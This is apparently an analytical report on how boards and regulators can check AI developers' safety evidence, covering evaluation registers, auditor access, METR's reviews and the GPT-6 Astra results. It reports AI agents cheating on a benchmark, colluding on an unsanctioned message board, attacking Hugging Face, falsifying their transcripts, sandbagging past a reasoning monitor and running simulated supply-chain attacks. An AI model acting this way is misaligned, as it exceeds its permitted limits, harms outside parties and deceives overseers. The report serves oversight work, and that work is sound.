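A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94 per cent. The FDA's files showed 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51 per cent. Of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, nine omitted the disappointing main result and two gave more prominence to a better one.

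The journal articles also overstated the drugs' average benefit over placebo by 32 per cent. It was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11 to 69 per cent.

The drugs still did better than placebo on the full data, so the missing trials affected only the apparent size of the benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had turned them down, and their study covers how well the drugs worked, not how safe they were. The FDA knew about the trials before anyone knew the results, so an unpublished trial could not mislead it in the way it misled doctors. A director who relies on a memo or a system card can be misled in the same way as the doctors.

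### What trial registration changed

A public registry gives everyone a list closer to the FDA's. The main American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but registrations lagged at first. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would require registration in advance, and the following year the registration rate rose by 73 per cent in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Under the current rules, which *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* summarises, the sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date.

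In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, an update under the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47 per cent), compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs, a figure based on a slightly different count from the 2008 paper's. The overstatement of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Six negative trials were still unpublished, five of them for vilazodone. The sample is small, and Turner and colleagues accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement without the new rules.

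Registration can also commit researchers to a main outcome before they know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome in advance. This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, since other things changed around 2000 too. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and could have claimed a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

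Registration does less when nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in 2015 and found undisclosed departures from the plan in 58. The articles contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles breached.

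Compliance with the duty to report trial results is also patchy. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6 per cent of the trials highly likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, the agency's website lists no fines in the last five years. The update by Turner and colleagues noted that uncollected fines had in theory passed $5 billion by early 2022.

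The FDA could calculate the 29.6 per cent figure only because the registry listed the trials. Before registration, nobody could have counted the missing results or written to the people responsible for them. An AI approver without a list of tests can't do either.

### A register for a model release

An evaluation register is a list, made before the results are known, of every safety test planned or run on a model. An entry for the invented cyber test might look like this:

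| Field | Example entry | What the approver can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Version saved on 3 August | Whether the tested version is the one that will ship |
| Safeguards | Off | Whether there is a matching test with them on |
| Planned threshold | Warning if the model solves 20 per cent of exercises at least once in ten attempts | Whether the team changed the measure after seeing the scores |
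| Date | Entered 10 August, run planned for 12 August | Whether the plan came before the result |
| Stopping rule | 40 exercises, ten attempts at each, no early stop | Whether the team stopped at a convenient moment |
| Abandoned runs | One, after 31 attempts; the network simulator failed | Whether a fault or an unwelcome score ended the run |

The team fills in the last field after the run and the rest before it. The threshold has to include the measure as well as the number. In the invented test, a threshold of "20 per cent" would have let the team choose whether it had been met, because the test's two success rates fell on opposite sides of 20 per cent. Developers' own policies are seldom this precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because their thresholds often relied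 on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

A stopping rule matters because a team that can stop when it likes gets more than one chance of a good score. Suppose a model would succeed in 25 per cent of attempts in the long run, and it passes the test if it succeeds in fewer than 20 per cent of attempts. If the team makes 40 independent attempts and counts the successes only at the end, the model passes 18 per cent of the time. If the team also checks after 20 attempts and stops there when the score is low enough to pass, that rises to 29 per cent. The team has not falsified any results, and may have stopped early only to save money.

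Developers that constantly test new checkpoints don't have to register each run by hand. They can file one entry for a standard set of automated tests, stating that it will run on every checkpoint, as long as the system records each run as it happens.

The antidepressant case suggests that the approver, or someone who reports to it, should hold the register and receive each entry before the evaluation starts. At a company this might be the board's secretary or the head of internal audit. Some boards would have to create the role, since seven of the twelve companies' policies scored zero for involving internal audit. A public approver could hold its own copy or leave one with an outside assessor.

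Whoever holds the register, the developer should be able to add dated amendments but not delete anything. If an entry is too sensitive to share in advance, the developer can instead deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing the text would produce a different code, so once the developer discloses the entry, the holder can check that it is the original.

### Checking the register against logs and compute

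A register is weak evidence of which tests were run if the developer can leave some out, but other records can reveal the missing ones. To run a test, a team has to load a checkpoint, send it thousands of prompts and usually start a simulated environment, and each step can leave an entry in a log. Work by outside testers also produces contracts and invoices.

To find tests missing from the register, a reviewer has to pick test jobs from the logs and look for them in the register. Checking in the other direction only confirms that the registered tests took place. If the register omits one test job in ten, a random sample of 30 from the logs will include at least one omission 96 per cent of the time. If it omits one in a hundred, that falls to 26 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect frequent omissions, but it is unlikely to find a single hidden run.

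Compute records offer a rougher check on totals. Suppose each attempt at the cyber exercises uses about two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The 400 registered attempts should then use about 800 million. If the records show 2.4 billion tokens in the same test environment, the extra 1.6 billion would be enough for two more complete runs. The approver can then ask what the extra tokens were used for, though the explanation may be innocent, such as debugging. This check works less well for a short questionnaire, which uses too little compute to stand out in the records.

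Developers may not want to reveal how they use their computers. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) address a similar worry. They want developers to report what share of their internal model use goes to models deployed for sensitive internal work, measured in computing operations, processor hours or tokens. Where the figures would reveal too much, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements. A register check needs even less disclosure, because the reviewer can inspect the logs at the developer's offices and report only the mismatches.

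### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals for AI evaluations resemble registration but mostly concern what developers report after testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for describing chemical and biological evaluations in model reports, and it cites the data fields of a registry for economics experiments. Some of its criteria accept a general statement about a family of tests in place of details about each one. That may be sensible in a public report, but it would be too loose for a register, because the approver could not tell whether a test was missing from the family.

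*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would have NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set this requirement. The medical editors' decision of 2004 is an encouraging precedent for this kind of pressure. But a developer can publish its own system card without a conference's approval, and reproducing the results it reports doesn't reveal any it left out.

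Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The fixed schedule is one useful element of registration, because developers can't choose when to report and a missing report is immediately visible.

Some medical and scientific journals use Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods before the researchers run it. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, though the major medical journals have been slow to adopt it. A safety committee could similarly comment on the most important test plans before the tests begin, when it can still ask for a harder test.

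### How a register can fail

If the register exempts exploratory work, a team can avoid scrutiny by calling a test "exploratory" and registering a formal version only if the score is good. Clinical trials offer similar opportunities. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that researchers altered the main outcome of a significant proportion of trials after the listed start and completion dates. According to *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, earlier research found that some teams left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results.

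The register should therefore include exploratory tests, labelled as exploratory before they are run. A developer could still change a plan for good reasons if it records the change. Goldacre and colleagues likewise counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared it. The developer should not cite an exploratory pass as support for a release, but it should report an exploratory failure, because a dangerous capability found in an informal test is still dangerous.

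Deliberate non-testing is harder to deal with, and a register may encourage it. Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the approver allows a release if it estimates the score to be at least 0.4. If the developer runs no test, the approver estimates 0.5 and allows the release. If the developer runs the test and has to report the score, it faces a 40 per cent chance of refusal, so it does better not to test. If the approver instead counts a missing test as a score of zero, the developer has to run the test to have any chance of release.

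That rule would be too harsh where no good test exists or where the test itself is dangerous. A reasonable version would require the developer to list, for each serious risk, the tests it considered and decided not to run, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. The approver could then accept the reason or treat the missing test as a bad sign. Some gaps would be visible from the register alone. For example, an entry marked "off" with no matching entry marked "on" would show the one-sided testing of safeguards that Bowen and colleagues criticised.

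A test that was never run leaves no log, so the reviewer has to look at planning documents and ask staff which proposals management turned down. Even these steps won't uncover risks nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave most companies a score near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

A complete register can also hide an important result among hundreds of routine ones. Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours to check each trial against its plan. At one hour each, one person would need about eight working weeks to check 300 register entries, and a committee may have only a few days. Before testing begins, the developer and the approver should agree on the few tests, perhaps ten, that will decide the release. The holder of the register can add to that list every entry that crossed its threshold, ended early or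 changed after registration. The approver should also choose a few of the remaining entries at random to review, because a developer that knows which entries nobody will read could hide a bad result in one of them.

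## Getting behind the summary to raw results, model access and outside reviewers

An approver with a register of tests knows which ones to ask about but must still decide how closely to examine each one. It can read the developer's account of a test, read the underlying records, try the model, or send in someone who can do all three. Few directors could do the technical work themselves, so in practice they decide how much access to demand for an adviser or outside reviewer.

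### From the system card to a desk inside the company

Reading the full system card takes little effort and can reveal important findings that a summary omits. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) made seven points about the launch, including the unwelcome one that the model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. But the overview left out findings by UK AISI and Apollo Research, which had both seen the model misbehave in simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes those findings at some length. Even so, the card includes only the tests and figures that OpenAI chose to publish, and readers can't check a percentage against the runs behind it.

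An unredacted internal report includes what the developer removed for security or commercial reasons. It may also explain more fully how staff reached their conclusion from the results. But it is still the developer's own argument, so if staff overlooked a grading error or dropped an awkward test, the unredacted version won't show it either.

Transcripts and logs let a reviewer regrade a result and recover what the summary left out, but they are poorer evidence of what a model was trying to do. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitoring model that read only Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly all of those from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. Reviewers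 should also ask for the raw reasoning rather than a summary, because UK AISI found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs.

With access to the model as customers will use it, reviewers can ask their own questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. Auditors can easily repeat their queries, the results reflect how the system behaves, and the risks are smaller than with deeper access. The main weakness is that a reviewer can mistake a refusal for inability. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the warning level of 80. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90. The model's ability probably lies between these scores, but a reviewer who can test the model only with its safeguards on will struggle to tell where.

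A version without safeguards removes much of that doubt. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors even more access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. They can't study the filters separately from the model, have to guess which of countless possible inputs matter, and can easily miss rare failures. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

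White-box access lets an auditor use the model's internal workings to construct stronger attacks, or train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability appears. Casper and colleagues add what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the code, the training data, the methods and the findings of internal evaluations. A board could grant this kind of access most easily, because it consists largely of documents and needs no special equipment.

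The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, since the minimum access for any audit can still be too little for a rigorous one. The main difficulty is security. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the model but can't copy its parameters, the numbers that make it work. This addresses theft but not accidents during testing. UK AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during one of its routine cyber evaluations, which involved 122 runs with seven models. On 1 October 2026, it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

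Staff interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a proposed test that management rejected or a dispute over a threshold. How much they reveal depends on whom the reviewer meets and how freely those people can talk, so it helps if managers are not in the room. A reviewer who stays with the team can watch staff make decisions and notice when a plan changes between formal reviews. But staff may still leave the reviewer out of a meeting, and someone who works beside a team for a year may become reluctant to criticise it.

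The costs and security risks are roughly as follows:

| Access | Main cost | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public system card | A few hours of reading | None beyond what is already public |
| Unredacted internal report | Days of an expert's time | A leak of trade secrets or hazardous details |
| Transcripts and logs | Weeks of reading, or heavy use of AI tools | A leak of attack methods or personal data |
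| Model with safeguards | Testers and computing time | Low, since users will soon have the same access |
| Model without safeguards | Specialist testers and an isolated test environment | Misuse, theft, or harm outside the test environment |
| Staff interviews | Time of busy researchers | A leak of confidential remarks |
| Continuing presence | Full-time specialists | One outsider gradually learns a great deal |

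More demanding levels of access aren't always more useful. Many boards would learn more from the unredacted report and a few private interviews, which would take little effort to arrange, than from a weekend of testing the finished model.

### How much assurance an audit can give

An approver that commissions an outside review needs a way to describe how deeply the reviewer could investigate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and assess its systems, processes and risks as a whole.

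AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It would give auditors more non-public information and reduce their reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company.

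No audit a board can buy today can therefore rule out a determined effort to mislead the auditor. Audits are still worth doing, since honest mistakes and careless selection are probably much more common. But an approver should record the audit's level along with its finding. Readers can't tell how much weight to give "Independent reviewers found no serious problem" unless they know how long the reviewers worked and whether they saw the company's records or only used a chat window.

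The proposal also recommends that auditors be able to set their own measures and criteria, which would make it harder for the developer to choose an easy test. The full report should go to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, though the public may get a redacted version. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also call for a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

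### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports illustrate what a careful outsider can do with a developer's written case. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what was withheld from the public. In its full review, METR (2025) says it also had non-public evidence from internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft critique of the report, written by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment.

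A board could easily make the same request for the internal critique. If the developer has a team whose job is to find weaknesses in the safety case, the board should read that team's critique as it stood before management responded.

METR disagreed more with the next report it reviewed, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, explained how its reviews of them differed, and promised a further review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly in the March version, but it had several objections to the strength of the reasoning. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment.

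Sensitivity is the chance that an assessment detects a problem that exists. In the earlier invented example, each test flagged 60 per cent of unsafe models, and one honest pass reduced the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. If the test actually flagged only 30 per cent, the same pass would leave the risk at about 16 per cent. An approver with every transcript could still badly misjudge the risk by getting the sensitivity wrong. The dispute also suggests that redaction was not the main weakness of Anthropic's report, since METR had seen the unredacted text and still disagreed about what the evidence proved.

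METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, examines another Anthropic document, the section of the company's February risk report on the danger from models that automate research and development. Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages that the public could not read, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer who has read the missing passages can say whether they matter, which ordinary readers can only guess.

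These reviews mostly test whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. They are less suited to finding evidence the developer never mentioned. To find that, a reviewer needs something closer to the raw records.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR got much closer to the raw records in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the flaw specified. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another through a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face,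 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. A review limited to products awaiting release would have missed that model, which supports Brundage and colleagues' argument for auditing whole companies.

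METR's access improved as the work went on. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added a broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the material. METR could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

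METR checked whether its transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the run that produced each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, though a little of what those agents did was missing. An approver's adviser could check a release file the same way, by picking results at random from one record and tracing them in another.

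The investigation also found that many agents worked on ways to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. At least 96 transcripts contained commands or outputs that differed from what had happened. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. No amount of access entirely solves this problem. Reviewers have usually treated raw logs as the final check on a developer's summary. They now also need to ask whether the model could have altered the logs, and to compare them with records the model couldn't access.

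METR disclosed other limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover the company's safeguards, the quality of its own inquiry, or how training had produced the behaviour. The team had so much text to read that it had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which made errors and tended to describe the attackers' conduct too charitably. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the participants in the incident. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the participants' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had contained more than a hundred.

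OpenAI published its own account the same day, at 37 pages to the outside report's 91 (Fortune, 2026). METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. The most important difference METR describes is in coverage. OpenAI had said in a conference talk earlier in August that agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's investigation covered neither subject.

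OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, and METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied, so an approver should be wary of treating their reports as independent confirmation of each other.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. These requests closely match the gaps in METR's own investigation.

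### Embedded evaluators and their independence

METR's team had to wait for each invitation, whereas an embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same kind of access on 12 September. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recall that pledge in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research.

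The independence of such an evaluator depends on its terms of engagement, most obviously payment. METR accepts computing credits from the companies but takes no payment for work of this kind. Other assessors may not be able to afford to do the same. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want people to observe a waiting period before moving from an auditor to a developer or the reverse. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A board could partly prevent this by choosing the evaluator and paying the fee from its own budget.

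The right to publish matters almost as much. Few developers will let an outside reviewer publish whatever it likes, and some redactions are sensible. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work whatever else OpenAI removed, and could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement reveals very little confidential information, and without it readers can't tell a harmless redaction from a serious one.

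An evaluator may also be less candid if the company can end its access at any time. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers. During the investigation, it knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and it says this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The pressure could be greater on an evaluator based permanently at the company. A contract could require the developer to give notice and explain its reasons to the approver before ending access, and could forbid it from ending access while a serious concern is unresolved.

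The last term is the easiest for a board to overlook. An evaluator who reports only to the developer's safety team informs management but not the board. The evaluator needs to send its unedited findings directly to the approver and meet with the approver without management present before a decision. If the approver is a public body, this may also require an exception to the confidentiality agreement.

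### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra allows a comparison between a developer's tests and those of outsiders. The main published results were these:

| Test | Published | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: refused prohibited cyber requests | 1 September | 91.5% | 59% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target outside its task | 1 September | No attempts | 56% |
| Apollo Research: falsified research data | 3 September | 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs |
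| UK AISI: attacked outside software projects in a simulation | 3 September | 60 of 499 runs | No figure given |
| UK AISI: later simulation of such attacks | 28 September | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra behaves better than its predecessor according to OpenAI's and Apollo's figures, but worse according to UK AISI's later figures. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measured different things under different conditions.

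OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports refusal rates of 59 per cent for an earlier model and 91.5 per cent for Astra on a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round a model's refusals. According to the system card, which appears to describe the same tests or very similar ones, other AI models wrote the prompts with instructions to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI accepts that this would be expected to lower the older models' scores, so the gap may be larger than it would be with fresh prompts. There is some evidence that the improvement is real, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, and Astra also did better against attackers that adapted to its answers. The tests covered the model alone, without the product's additional filters.

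The planted-target test, which OpenAI calls a honeypot test, grew out of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a second, easier target in the surrounding systems, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. It also switched off the cyber safeguards that could have blocked an attack. Astra made no attempt on the planted target. The system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4 per cent at maximum reasoning effort, slightly below the 56 per cent OpenAI had announced two days earlier. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a third figure, from the launch announcement, of 48 per cent for how often Sol went beyond its authorised target. That figure may come from a different setting or test. These differences hardly affect the comparison with Astra, but an approver could reasonably ask what explains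 them.

A result of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. If a model makes no attempts in 50 independent runs, its true rate of attempts could still be nearly 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 runs without an attempt, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent, but it applies only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI makes a similar point and notes that its test involved only two planted services. In another OpenAI test, Astra looked for a way round a warning or access restriction in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but someone who saw only the zero would have too favourable an impression of Astra.

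UK AISI's first simulation placed Astra in a difficult cyber exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach a real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, this fell to 2 of 500 runs.

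One change to the instructions reduced the rate thirtyfold. This may explain part of the contrast with OpenAI's tests, if some tests made the limits clearer to the model than others did. It also suggests that an approver could require products built on the model to state their limits explicitly as a condition of release. The two remaining cases are a reason not to rely on that condition alone.

In later results published on 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates as 29.2 and 6.3 per cent respectively. The tests used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and the rates count only completed attacks. Completing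 an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the difference may reflect Astra's greater ability. OpenAI's planted-target test counted attempts, which are a better measure of willingness.

Astra often considered whether UK AISI's first exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If the model attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. But UK AISI pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real setting as simulated before exceeding their limits in earlier incidents. UK AISI was still studying the effect when OpenAI published the card.

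The public record doesn't show who knew what at the time of the decision. OpenAI had its own results by 1 September. It published UK AISI's first results and Apollo's on 3 September, so it had those by then. The rates of 29.2 and 6.3 per cent became public on 28 September. UK AISI used a pre-release version, but that doesn't establish when it ran the test or told OpenAI. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* states which results the SSC had when it cleared the release.

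The contrast therefore does not show that anyone withheld the later figures. But a committee with only the 1 September figures would have had a more favourable picture than one that had read the full system card. To find out which position the SSC was in, a later reviewer would need the committee's papers and the dates it received them.

### What to ask about a test

The Astra results suggest several questions that an approver can put to a developer or an outside tester without any technical training:

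- Which checkpoint did they test, and how does it differ from the one for release? Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version", which is reassuring only if somebody can say what changed afterwards.
- Which safeguards were on, and what exactly did the instructions allow? UK AISI's two versions of the same exercise gave 12 per cent and 0.4 per cent.
- How much effort did the model and the testers make? The answer should cover reasoning time, tools, the number of attempts, and whether a refusal counted as a failure.
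- How long did the testers have, and what did they leave unfinished? Apollo had three days, and full-speed access to the model's reasoning for only two of them. UK AISI could not complete its tests of whether monitors would catch Astra during longer tasks.
- How often did the model recognise the test, and do the results change without those runs?

Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. A committee that received only Apollo's figure of 17 in 10,000 would probably have been much more reassured than Apollo was.

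OpenAI tried to account for test awareness separately by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, its predecessor. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had written that it might be in a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on test awareness that the models stated. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and Astra can do much more without written reasoning than Sol can. UK AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol.

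## What a board can demand, and how boards have been left uninformed

Directors can usually ask for more than an outside reviewer can, because they are entitled to see the company's confidential information. This access helps little if nobody tells them a release is coming, or if they accept a description of a safety review without asking for its record. Both seem to have happened at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023.

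Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI company. He accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's founding purpose, and former directors and executives testified at the trial in spring 2026. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had kept his directors informed about safety. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an interview, but some witnesses had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and had a reason to justify that decision. Other details come only from journalists' accounts of private conversations and documents.

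### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when a nonprofit board controlled the organisation and was meant to put its public mission ahead of profit. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. Musk's side called Zilis as a witness, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

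There is strong evidence that OpenAI's board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release, but the reason is less clear. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the GPT-4 that OpenAI was already testing, so management may not have thought of it as a major release. Toner concluded, more harshly, that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him.

Altman also allegedly gave OpenAI's board false information about safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, had a joint safety board to review models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman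 is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar claim from Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker. Farrow says Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

The approval records are not public, so this remains an allegation. Toner has made the point on the record only in general terms. In a 2024 interview, included in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, making it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. Even accurate records would have had limits, since Toner testified that the safety board's methods only gradually became "somewhat less slapdash".

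Also in 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India as part of its Bing search engine before the joint safety board had approved the model. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan noted in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied this and then reversed its position. The test is fairly well established, but the accounts of what OpenAI's directors heard about it come from press reports. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes The New Yorker's account, in which an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned during many hours of briefing. Windows Central relays much the same story from the Wall Street Journal, though the Journal and The New Yorker may have relied on the same sources.

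OpenAI's share of the responsibility is also unclear. thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test, but Madhyamam, citing The New Yorker's investigation, reports that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam adds that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, the key question is when Altman found out, which the published accounts don't settle.

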